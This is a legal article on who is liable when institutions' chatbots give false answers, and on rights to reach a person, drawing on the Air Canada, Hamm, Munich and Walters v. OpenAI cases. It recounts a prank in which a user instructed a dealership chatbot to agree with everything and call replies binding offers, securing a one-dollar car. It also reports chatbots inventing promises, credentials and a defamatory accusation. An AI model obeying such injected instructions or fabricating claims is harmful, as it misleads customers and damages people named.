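# Liability for what institutions' chatbots say, and the right to reach a person

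## Chatbots in customer service and the legal ideas that apply to them

A customer service chatbot is a computer program that answers an institution's customers, in writing or by voice, in place of a member of staff. Airlines, banks, shops and public agencies use chatbots because they cost little per conversation and are available at all hours. They also make mistakes, such as promising a refund that an airline's rules do not allow, or repeatedly sending a customer whose bank card was stolen to the same four menu options until she gives up.

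Liability law determines who bears the loss when a customer relies on a chatbot's false answer. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. Newer statutes let people insist on dealing with a person. The EU has such a rule for financial services sold online, Spain has one for customer service more broadly, and California's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two areas of law are connected in practice because a customer who can reach an employee can often get a false answer corrected before it causes a loss.

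A chatbot usually involves two companies. The deployer is the institution that offers the chatbot to its customers, regardless of who wrote the software. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the chatbot product. A bank's customers, for example, deal with the bank, which is the deployer, and rarely learn the developer's name.

### Menus, stored answers and language models

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, an early chatbot that matched patterns in a user's typing and replied from a script. It often got stuck in loops of dialogue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a customer service bill. The committee describes three main chatbot designs in use today, and each can misinform people in a different way.

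In a scripted menu, staff write every question and answer in advance and arrange them as a tree, which the customer clicks through. Such a chatbot gives false information only when someone wrote something false or didn't update the menu after a change, such as a new returns policy. A more common fault is that the menu has no option for a problem nobody foresaw, so the customer can only go back to the top and start again.

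A retrieval chatbot lets the customer type freely, then searches the message for keywords and returns the stored answer that fits them best. That answer is usually true, but it may address a different question. For example, someone who asks about a refund for a broken kettle may get the rules for unwanted kettles. Rewording the question seldom helps, because the new wording tends to contain the same keywords. The customer can get stuck in a doom loop, an exchange that keeps returning them to the same unhelpful place. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, reported hearing from bank customers who had received "rudimentary, circular answers" pointing them to lists of frequently asked questions.

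A language model instead composes a new answer to each question. A developer first trains the model on an enormous quantity of text until it can continue a passage, piece by piece, with words that are likely to come next. The deployer then adds instructions and usually connects the model to the deployer's policy pages, so that it can draw on relevant passages when it answers. If a passage is out of date, the answer will be too. If the passage doesn't cover the customer's question, the model may fill the gap with whatever such policies normally contain, and the result reads as smoothly as a correct answer would. People in the field call this a hallucination. Hallucinations are awkward for a deployer because the false sentence isn't in any document that someone could have proofread, and the next customer with the same question may get a different answer.

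Loops are also harder to spot in this design, because a language model can produce apologies, reworded replies and repeated requests for the order number that make the conversation seem to be progressing. It can also produce a promise that a colleague will call back even if it isn't connected to a system for booking calls.

Many deployers combine the designs, using buttons to identify the customer and a language model to respond to whatever she types afterwards. In 2023, the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* already described banks moving from simple rule-based chatbots towards language models.

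### How many institutions use them

Official surveys of businesses mostly cover AI, so they probably miss many chatbots that are plain menus. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has some of the clearest figures. In the second quarter of 2026, 19.2% of Canadian businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services over the previous year, and 28.2% of those used virtual agents or chatbots. That is roughly 5% of all businesses, up from 3% a year earlier. The same calculation gives about 14% for businesses with 100 or more employees. A survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner suggests a lower overall share. Western Standard reported that 16% of businesses used AI in 2025 and that 15% of those used it for customer service, which is between 2% and 3% of all businesses.

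Finance is well ahead, though the figures scatter widely:

| Who answered | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial firms worldwide, 2026 | AI customer support, at pilot stage or beyond | 74% |
| EU banks, 2025 | General-purpose or agentic AI in any consumer-facing process | 55% |
| UK financial firms, October 2026 | AI agents for automated customer communications | 16% (34% with planned use) |

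The worldwide figure, from Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), includes trials. The EU figure, from the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025), includes fraud alerts and tools that help call-centre staff, which are not chatbots. The UK figure, the narrowest, is based on 105 firms that answered detailed questions from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, as reported in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A firm whose chatbot only looks up stored answers might reasonably have left it out. European insurers are more cautious. EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance authority, surveyed 347 of them and found that most of their customer-facing generative AI, such as chatbots and voicebots, was still at the proof-of-concept stage. The insurers named hallucination more often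 than any other risk.

About 14% of American retail businesses used AI for any purpose in spring 2026, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The retail figure is a rough upper limit on the share of shops using chatbots. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the US federal government listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before. Rea (2026), writing for a government events site, puts the number of federal chatbots at 180 or more.

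All these percentages count institutions, and large institutions adopt AI more often than small ones, so people encounter chatbots far more often than a figure like 5% suggests. The ten largest US commercial banks all had chatbots by 2022, and the CFPB estimates that about 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot that year.

### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a woman in England orders a coffee machine online for £180, and it stops heating on the twentieth day after delivery. The shop takes back unwanted goods for 14 days, but under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a buyer generally has 30 days to reject goods that were defective on delivery and get her money back. If the fault was there from the start, she has ten days left to claim the refund she is owed.

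A customer who opens a chat window and sees a photograph with the words "Hi, I'm Sophie" may take the chatbot for a person. People give more weight to an answer when they believe a clerk has looked at their order, and they don't ask for a human if they think they already have one. A California statute, as summarised by the Assembly committee, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase, a sale or a vote. Disclosing the bot is a complete defence. A chatbot that handles refunds is not obviously being used to sell anything, so the statute might well not cover "Sophie".

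The buyer types that her machine has broken and she wants her money back. A menu would offer her "unwanted item" or "wrong size". A retrieval chatbot would find the word "refund" and display the 14-day policy. A language model working from the same policy page would reply that she is no longer eligible. Only the language model would generate a false statement about her case, but all three would leave her with the false belief that she can't get a refund. A chatbot could also overstate her rights. If it told her that she had 60 days to get a refund on a faulty machine, she might wait until day 45, by which time the shop could insist on trying a repair first.

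Meanwhile, the buyer has suffered a less visible harm. Under the Act, she may reject goods by anything she says or does, as long as it is clear enough for the trader to understand. Her message arguably met that test, and a trained clerk would have recorded a rejection, but the chatbot records a returns query and closes it. Missing a legal request matters even more in banking, where a customer's report of an unauthorised payment can start a deadline for the bank to investigate. Katten's *Is Your AI Intelligent Enough?* summarises the CFPB's position as being that financial firms should use a chatbot only if it can recognise when a consumer is exercising her legal rights and respond accordingly.

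Suppose the customer now asks for a person. Passing a conversation from the chatbot to a member of staff is called a handover, and either the customer or the chatbot can initiate it. A good handover includes the transcript, so she doesn't have to start again. A bad chatbot asks her to rephrase or sends her back to the returns page instead of handing her over. The deployer may not notice, because a common measure of success is the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a human. A customer who gives up raises that rate as much as one who gets her answer. The Assembly committee cites an Ipsos white paper in which 35% of respondents thought that chatbots solved their problems effectively and 85% said they usually needed a human in the end.

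By day 31 she has lost the simple way to get her money back, unless she can show that she rejected the machine on day 20. The only transcript may be on the shop's servers.

### Contact with a person and review by a person

Some laws would help her once she asked for staff. A right to human contact entitles a customer to speak or write to a person instead of an automated system. It does not specify what that person must be able to do, so a clerk who reads out the same 14-day policy may satisfy it.

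A right to human review entitles someone to have a person reconsider a decision that an automated system has made about them. The standard example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Where the law permits such a decision, the person affected can generally obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome, none of which requires a telephone call.

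The coffee machine example shows why these rights, which people often confuse, should be kept separate. A chatbot that recites the wrong policy has arguably made no decision to review, so the buyer needs to reach a person. If the shop's software had instead scored her as a likely fraudster and closed her account, talking to someone who could not reopen it would help her very little.

### Four legal routes after a false answer

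**Negligent misrepresentation** is a claim for loss caused by a careless false or misleading statement, and is recognized in Canada, England and the United States. Only the person who suffered the loss can bring it. She must show that the deployer owed her a duty of care, that the statement was false or misleading, that the deployer was careless in letting it go out, that she reasonably relied on it, and that she suffered a loss as a result. Her reliance was reasonable if an ordinary person in her position would also have trusted the statement. A deployer will usually dispute this by pointing to a correct page elsewhere on its site or to a notice that the chatbot may make mistakes. Carelessness is also harder to establish for a chatbot than for a clerk who misreads a policy, because there is no settled standard for how much a business must test a language model before letting it answer customers.

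Under contract law, the customer can argue that the chatbot's answer was a promise the deployer must keep, whether or not the deployer took care. She has to show that a reasonable person would have taken the words as a serious commitment, and that she gave something in return, typically by buying. This favours customers who asked before they paid. In England, a promise made to the coffee machine's owner three weeks after the sale would be difficult to enforce as a contract.

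The deployer may argue that nobody authorised the chatbot to promise anything. When a human made the promise, the doctrine of **apparent authority** answers this argument. A business that lets someone appear to speak for it is bound by what that person agrees to within the apparent role, whatever its private instructions were. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot strictly be an agent, but a court can apply the same reasoning or, more simply, treat the chatbot's words as the deployer's own, like any other text on its website. Under the US E-SIGN Act, a contract is not invalid merely because an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, if the program's action is legally attributable to the party concerned. The courts are left with the harder question of when it is attributable. The customer must also have acted in good faith. In 2023 a prankster got a Californian car dealer's chatbot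 to agree to sell a new vehicle for one dollar, and a court would be very unlikely to enforce that agreement.

A **deceptive practice** is conduct likely to mislead consumers on a point that matters to their choices. A public authority can punish it without any customer suing, and usually need not prove that the business meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the federal rule. Consumers cannot sue under the federal statute themselves, but many state laws give them this right, called a private right of action. California's unfair competition law, for instance, lets people sue if they have lost money or property. In some European countries, competitors and consumer associations can also go to court. Authorities have limited staff and tend to pursue patterns of misconduct, so this route suits cases where a chatbot's misleading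 answers cost thousands of people a few pounds each, too little for any of them to sue over.

**Product liability** lets a person injured by a defective product claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. She must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It does not compensate purely financial loss, such as the missing £180. If the chatbot had told the buyer to open the machine while it was plugged in and she had received a shock, she might have a claim.

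That claim could reach the developer. The other claims would mainly be against the deployer, because it dealt with the customer, even if it did not build the software. Deployers often use software built by others. In the UK survey that DIGIT reported, third parties supplied 39% of financial firms' AI systems, and EIOPA found that insurers rely heavily on bought-in products. The EU's AI Act places most duties on the "provider", a term that includes a business that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name, so a shop that commissions "Sophie" may be both provider and deployer. A deployer that has paid a customer can try to recover the money from its developer, but the amount it recovers will depend largely on their contract, and software suppliers commonly cap their liability.

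## Air Canada and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in a passenger's immediate family. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, and the dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. The tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on written evidence alone.

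### One click from the correct rule

According to the chatbot's reply, which Moffatt saved as a screenshot, people who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page headed "Bereavement travel". The policy on that page excluded requests made after the trip.

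Moffatt also called Air Canada that day to ask about the size of the discount, and an employee said the fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. So Moffatt spoke to a person on the first day and still did not learn of the mistake. An employee can correct a chatbot's false answer only if it comes up, so a right to reach a person is of limited help to someone who has no reason to doubt the chatbot.

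Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, the day before the flight home, so for that ticket the application arguably met even the page's stricter rule. The tribunal did not address this. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline the screenshot. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. They could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed $880.

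### The five elements, one by one

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, read Moffatt's complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt never used those words. Rivers took the five elements of the claim from a 1993 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada.

Rivers held, in one sentence, that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Air Canada was a service provider and Moffatt was a consumer. Moffatt had not yet bought a ticket when the chatbot answered, so the duty evidently extends to people still deciding whether to buy.

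Whether the statement was misleading was hardly in dispute either, given the linked page and the representative's email.

The weak part of the decision is Rivers's finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He reasoned that the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another. Those are good reasons for a customer to trust a chatbot, but they don't identify anything that Air Canada should have done and failed to do. Nobody told the tribunal who had written the answer, whether the policy had changed since, or how the airline tested the chatbot. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets this gap and points out that Air Canada might have defended itself by describing how the chatbot was trained and tested, and arguing that the answer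 was inaccurate but not negligent. Without that evidence, the tribunal came close to inferring carelessness from the error itself. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) goes further and suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

The airline's best argument on reliance was that the link led to the correct rule. Rivers rejected it because Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the website was accurate and another was not. That seems right for a plain question that got a plain answer, since few people click through to check a rule they have just read.

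As for loss, Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. Moffatt had looked into the discount before booking and pursued the refund diligently afterwards, which supported that account.

### The "separate legal entity"

Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but it did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is interactive but still part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline is responsible for all the information on the site, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

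Press reports usually attribute the idea that the chatbot was a separate entity to Air Canada, but that wording is the tribunal's paraphrase of the airline's argument. The actual argument was in one way more extreme, because it would also have freed Air Canada from answering for its human staff. It may have come from a standard term that airline tickets have long carried, under which no "agent, servant or representative" of the carrier may alter the contract. If the employee who wrote Air Canada's submissions had that term in mind, the argument was about who can change a fare rule, not about the chatbot's legal status.

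Academic lawyers discussed other possibilities on a mailing list that week. Steve Hedley of University College Cork called the problem "only rather superficially analyzed" in an exchange with Daly, Allan and Low (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Barry Allan wondered whether the airline had borrowed from defamation cases in which courts declined to hold Google responsible for automated search results. Kelvin Low thought the tribunal's answer had to be correct, because a business may use whatever technology it likes to make statements but must expect to be liable if they are false.

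Older cases support Low. Sookman cites a 1972 decision in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, and a British Columbia judgment in which the judge wrote that "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." Both courts reasoned that a computer has no will and does what its programmers direct. That describes a scripted menu well but is less accurate for a language model, because no programmer chose the sentence that misled the customer. A court dealing with a hallucination would therefore need a somewhat different reason to reach the same result.

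### The award and its arithmetic

The tribunal aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. It measured the loss as the price paid minus the market value of the flights. Rivers took the market value to be the $380 that the employee had quoted by telephone. Air Canada was best placed to prove a different fare but offered no evidence, so he inferred that it had none that would help its case. He then added to the $380 the taxes and charges that Moffatt would still have paid on the cheaper tickets.

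Two of the sums are wrong. The table gives the correct totals in Canadian dollars, with the tribunal's figure in brackets where it differs.

| | To Toronto | To Vancouver | Both flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 794.98 | 845.38 | 1,640.36 (1,630.36) |
| Bereavement fare | 380.00 | 380.00 | 760.00 |
| Fixed charges | 62.12 | 67.12 | 129.24 |
| Sales tax | 22.11 | 58.13 | 80.24 |
| Price Moffatt should have paid | 464.23 (474.23) | 505.25 | 969.48 (979.48) |
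| Damages | 330.75 | 340.13 | 670.88 (650.88) |

Each of the two slips favoured the airline by $10, so the award of $650.88 is $20 lower than the tribunal's own figures imply. Moffatt had calculated a loss of $880.36, which is the price of the two tickets minus $760. Rivers, working from the wrong total, reduced this to $870.36.

The full order came to $812.02, including $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Air Canada asked for credit for a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt had not accepted the coupon, and Rivers refused. Excluding interest and fees, the airline paid roughly what it would have paid by honouring the chatbot's answer.

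### What the tribunal never saw

The decision does not bind any court, or even other members of the same tribunal, but lawyers abroad cite it. No reported case in South Africa has tested the point. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, call the decision instructive and think South African courts could plausibly follow it.

The decision's persuasive force depends on its reasoning, and Air Canada gave Rivers little material to reason from. An employee represented the airline. Paul Daly, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, noted in the mailing-list exchange that parties generally may not use lawyers before this tribunal. Air Canada relied on its Domestic Tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers within Canada, but did not file the relevant part. Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know that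 it is not enough to describe a contract without producing it, and treated the contractual defence as unproven.

The airline also told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, suggested that it might have been a rule-based program with an outdated script. A spokesperson later partly confirmed this, telling the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine that the airline had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available (*Proving AI's misrepresentations*). Sookman concluded that the decision merely affirms long-standing law on programmed computers and offers no insight into AI chatbots.

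That is a little too strong. The part about reliance does not depend on the technology, because a customer can't tell a stored answer from a generated one. He has a point about carelessness, though. If the answer was stored text, somebody at Air Canada either approved a false sentence or left it online after the rule changed, and carelessness is easy to believe. If the model hallucinated the answer, nobody did either of those things. The customer would then have to show that the deployer tested too little, gave the model poor source material or ignored earlier complaints, and the deployer holds most of that evidence.

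When a chatbot uses a language model, the model's developer might also be liable. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told National Magazine that the big unanswered question was whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. If the company that deployed the chatbot tried to recover its loss from the developer, the developer would probably argue that the deployer had trained the product badly. Kirsten Thompson of the law firm Dentons compared this to an employer suing a staffing agency over a bad temp. The dispute would matter to a customer like Moffatt mainly if the deployer could not pay.

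### Would a disclaimer, a tariff or a silly promise have mattered?

Sookman notes that Air Canada does not appear to have relied on website terms disclaiming errors, though such terms are common. Speaking to National Magazine, he asked whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI when you know such systems can be unreliable. McMillan recommends warning notices but cautions that they may not fully protect a company.

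A notice's value as a defence would depend largely on how specific it was. A general line such as "this assistant can make mistakes" doesn't tell the customer which answer is wrong. She would have to check everything elsewhere on the site, and Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to do that. A notice beside the answer, telling passengers to confirm before booking that they can claim after travel, would have been a far better defence, because Moffatt would have known what to check. Courts in Munich, Georgia and Hangzhou have since ruled on AI warnings.

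The missing tariff might have mattered more. Low wondered whether it contained an entire agreement clause, which limits the contract to its written terms, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer. Either that clause or a ban on staff altering the contract would be a strong defence to a claim that the chatbot made a binding promise. But Moffatt claimed for loss caused by careless information, which an airline can give without changing any contract. To defeat that claim, Air Canada would probably have needed a term that clearly excluded liability for wrong information, and a tribunal willing to enforce it against a consumer.

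An absurd promise is the easiest of the three to deal with. In 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, pranked a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, whose chat window ran on ChatGPT. He first instructed the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then offered one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, which sells for more than US$50,000, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer did not hand over a car, and no court ruled on the offer.

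Bakke would have lost under almost any legal theory, because he had effectively dictated the promise himself, can't have believed it, and spent nothing in reliance on it. Moffatt didn't dictate the chatbot's promise, spent money in reliance on it, and could believe it, since airlines do have rules like a 90-day refund window.

Harder cases lie in between. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British shop whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount code. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, leaving the customer with no obvious loss. Under the apparent authority test that the article applies, an 80% discount is doubtful, though some shops do hold clearance sales. Robert Brown, a homeowner in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, has a better argument. He turned down a warranty company's first offer, which would have cost him $1,800,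 and asked in the chat for the maximum payout of $3,000 instead. The chat reply was a clear acceptance. According to Brown, his contract allowed the company to pay cash instead of making a repair, so he was asking for something it could ordinarily grant.

### The clinic in Hamm and the complaint against Santander

A German court has since heard a case about a chatbot that did hallucinate. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. When asked for their exact title, it gave "specialists in aesthetic medicine", which is not a recognised specialism in Germany. Neither man had completed any specialist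 training.

Aesthetify disabled the chatbot as soon as the association complained. It then had the chatbot reprogrammed with an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. But it refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. In court it argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could have foreseen the answers, and that an outside firm had built it using only Aesthetify's own web texts, which contained no such error.

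On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. It held that the chatbot was the company's technical means of communicating with customers, and that the quick repair proved the company had enough control over it. No human had decided on the individual answers, but that did not matter because the company had decided to put the chatbot on its website. The judges added that if the law had required carelessness, they would have found it. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the company should have expected the question and fixed the chatbot before launch.

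This reasoning fills the gap left by the older computer cases because it rests on the deployer's control over the system and its choice to use it, not on whether a programmer intended the words. The court also rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes. It held that many people trust computer-generated answers more because they think machines err less than humans, though it cited no survey to support this. Its more convincing reason was that a company would be unlikely to install a chatbot if it thought its customers distrusted them.

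Because the judgment concerned a deceptive practice, the association did not have to identify a victim, and no patient received compensation. The company must stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it must pay the association €260 in costs. The judges expressly left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a slanted question, as Bakke did. They also allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper wrote the same month that it knew of no similar decision in the United States.

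In Britain, by contrast, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, rejected a Santander customer's complaint in early 2026. The customer, "Mr W", needed his full credit card number and did not have the card. The bank's chatbot did not help him, and he then telephoned but hung up after about three and a half minutes with an automated menu. The ombudsman accepted Mr W's account but thought the menu would probably have connected him to an employee had he waited. He could also have found the number by logging in to his account, or perhaps by walking to a branch 10 to 15 minutes away.

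Moffatt won even though the right answer was elsewhere on the website, while the ombudsman held the other routes open to Mr W against him. The outcomes differed because Santander's chatbot had not told Mr W anything false. He had lost time and patience, and the ombudsman was deciding what was fair, not ruling on a misrepresentation claim. Customers who get stuck may therefore have a much weaker case than those who are misled. Mr W also had no transcript to rely on, because Santander kept chats only from customers who had logged in first.

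### Rules against blaming the AI

Some legislatures have ruled out the autonomy defence by statute. Utah's rule took effect on 1 May 2024, less than three months after the Moffatt decision. Under the Utah Code (2024), a business accused of violating certain consumer protection statutes could not defend itself by arguing that generative AI had made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) repealed that section and re-enacted the rule elsewhere. It is now section 13-77-102, in the Utah Code's chapter on *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and legislators last amended it in 2026.

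The rule applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces, so it would not help a customer who sues for negligent misrepresentation. It also covers only systems that are trained on data and produce "non-scripted outputs". Air Canada's chatbot would probably fall outside that definition if the spokesperson described it correctly.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers far more. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule's scope includes private negligence claims. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the fault.

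Those exceptions leave a deployer with many possible arguments. Aesthetify argued both that its chatbot acted autonomously and that nobody could have foreseen its answers. In California, AB 316 would now bar only the first argument, although a deployer will find it hard to call hallucinations unforeseeable when the whole industry warns of them. A customer suing for negligent misrepresentation must still prove carelessness. The argument that AB 316 rules out had already failed in British Columbia without any statute. The law may matter more in suits against developers, some of whom, according to the US law firm Baker Botts, had tried the defence.

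The UK has no equivalent statute, but its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published the guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. It states that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the consumer law behind it is, and a breach can cost a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

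The CMA also describes what a careful deployer does, which the Moffatt decision covers in the least detail. It says the business should test the agent before launch, make sure it respects customers' statutory rights, and then have someone with suitable experience regularly review real conversations and complaints. In its refund example, the CMA tells businesses to check that the agent has understood what kind of refund the customer is asking for and applied the right time limit. If the agent keeps making such mistakes, the business should correct its instructions quickly. A court could use these steps to judge whether a deployer took reasonable care, and a deployer that had followed them would have the kind of evidence that Air Canada never produced.

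## Courts in Munich, Georgia and Hangzhou on AI disclaimers

Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots misdescribed the companies' own services. Google, OpenAI and their competitors run AI systems that answer questions about almost anything, including people and firms the companies have never dealt with, and they commonly warn users that the answers may be wrong. Google lost a case over one such answer in Munich. OpenAI won in Georgia and a Chinese developer won in Hangzhou, and in both cases the company's warnings counted in its favour. The same warning would probably protect a bank or an airline much less, because a bank, for example, is the best source on its own fees and its customers have few other places to check.

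### Google's summary about two publishers

In January 2026 somebody searched Google for the online shop of a Munich publishing house. As they typed the name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The results page showed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages. It opened with "yes", stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. The regional court in Munich treated the alleged links to dubious companies as untrue (LG München I, 2026). One of the sources cited in the summary, a law firm's warning about a different business, didn't mention the publisher.

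The publisher and a second company in its group complained on 2 February, by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the companies to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same summary. On 28 May the court granted a preliminary injunction, a provisional order to stop. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the listed claims. The companies had not asked for damages.

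Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2018 that search engines need to act only once someone points out an obvious violation, because people could not find their way around the internet without them and no operator can check every page in advance. The Munich judges refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews. They held that the statement was Google's own because the model had phrased and arranged the answer itself and, above all, had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had also chosen to offer the AI and alone could influence its algorithms. The judges added that people can search the web without summaries, and that Google could have compared this one with the pages it was based on.

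Whether Google had been careful was irrelevant, because under German law a person whose rights are being infringed can demand that the infringer stop without proving fault. The judges considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after a complaint. They did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not made the comparison.

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users can follow the links and know that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges thought this might well be true but held Google liable. A speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if the reader could have disproved it with more research. German courts apply the same rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read the headline and never open the paper. The overview made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers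 had no reason to look further. The judges added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link behind them.

The court therefore rejected an argument about what users generally know, and did not have to rule on the effect of a prominent warning. The summary was labelled as AI, and users could open further explanations from a three-dot menu. A company that displays "this answer may be wrong" next to every summary could argue that its readers did have a reason to check. It would still have to overcome the judges' point that the possibility of checking doesn't excuse a false statement.

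The ruling was not final in June 2026. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor, who covered the case for Deutsche Welle, and So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). In an earlier, similar ruling, a Hamburg court held the operator of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, liable for a publicly accessible false claim that an association received government money, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, compares the Munich ruling with another German decision and finds that the courts took different approaches but both started from the principle that a provider loses the search engine's privileges once users understand the AI's output as the provider's own statement.

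### ChatGPT and the radio host

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. Then he gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet, but when he kept trying, it produced a summary anyway. In this summary the foundation was accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money, when it had actually accused the attorney general of harassing it.

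Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint. He knew within 90 minutes that the summary was false. Walters still sued OpenAI for defamation, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted the company summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

Cason first held that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as stating "actual facts". Two sets of warnings supported this. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's terms of use warned users that output "may not always be accurate" and required them to evaluate it. During the conversation, ChatGPT also generated messages that it could not open the link and that its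 knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. These messages were far more informative than the terms of use, because they showed Riehl that this particular summary could not be based on the document.

Riehl also disbelieved the output, and the ruling doesn't separate his disbelief from the warnings. Cason considered a user who knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", had seen the disclaimers, and would have checked. She also wrote that the output had no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe the accusation. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if disclaimers alone are enough, nobody will be able to bring this kind of lawsuit. The ruling can be read more narrowly, because a reader who had never heard of the foundation, and whose chatbot had not just admitted that it couldn't open the file,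 would be in a different position from Riehl's.

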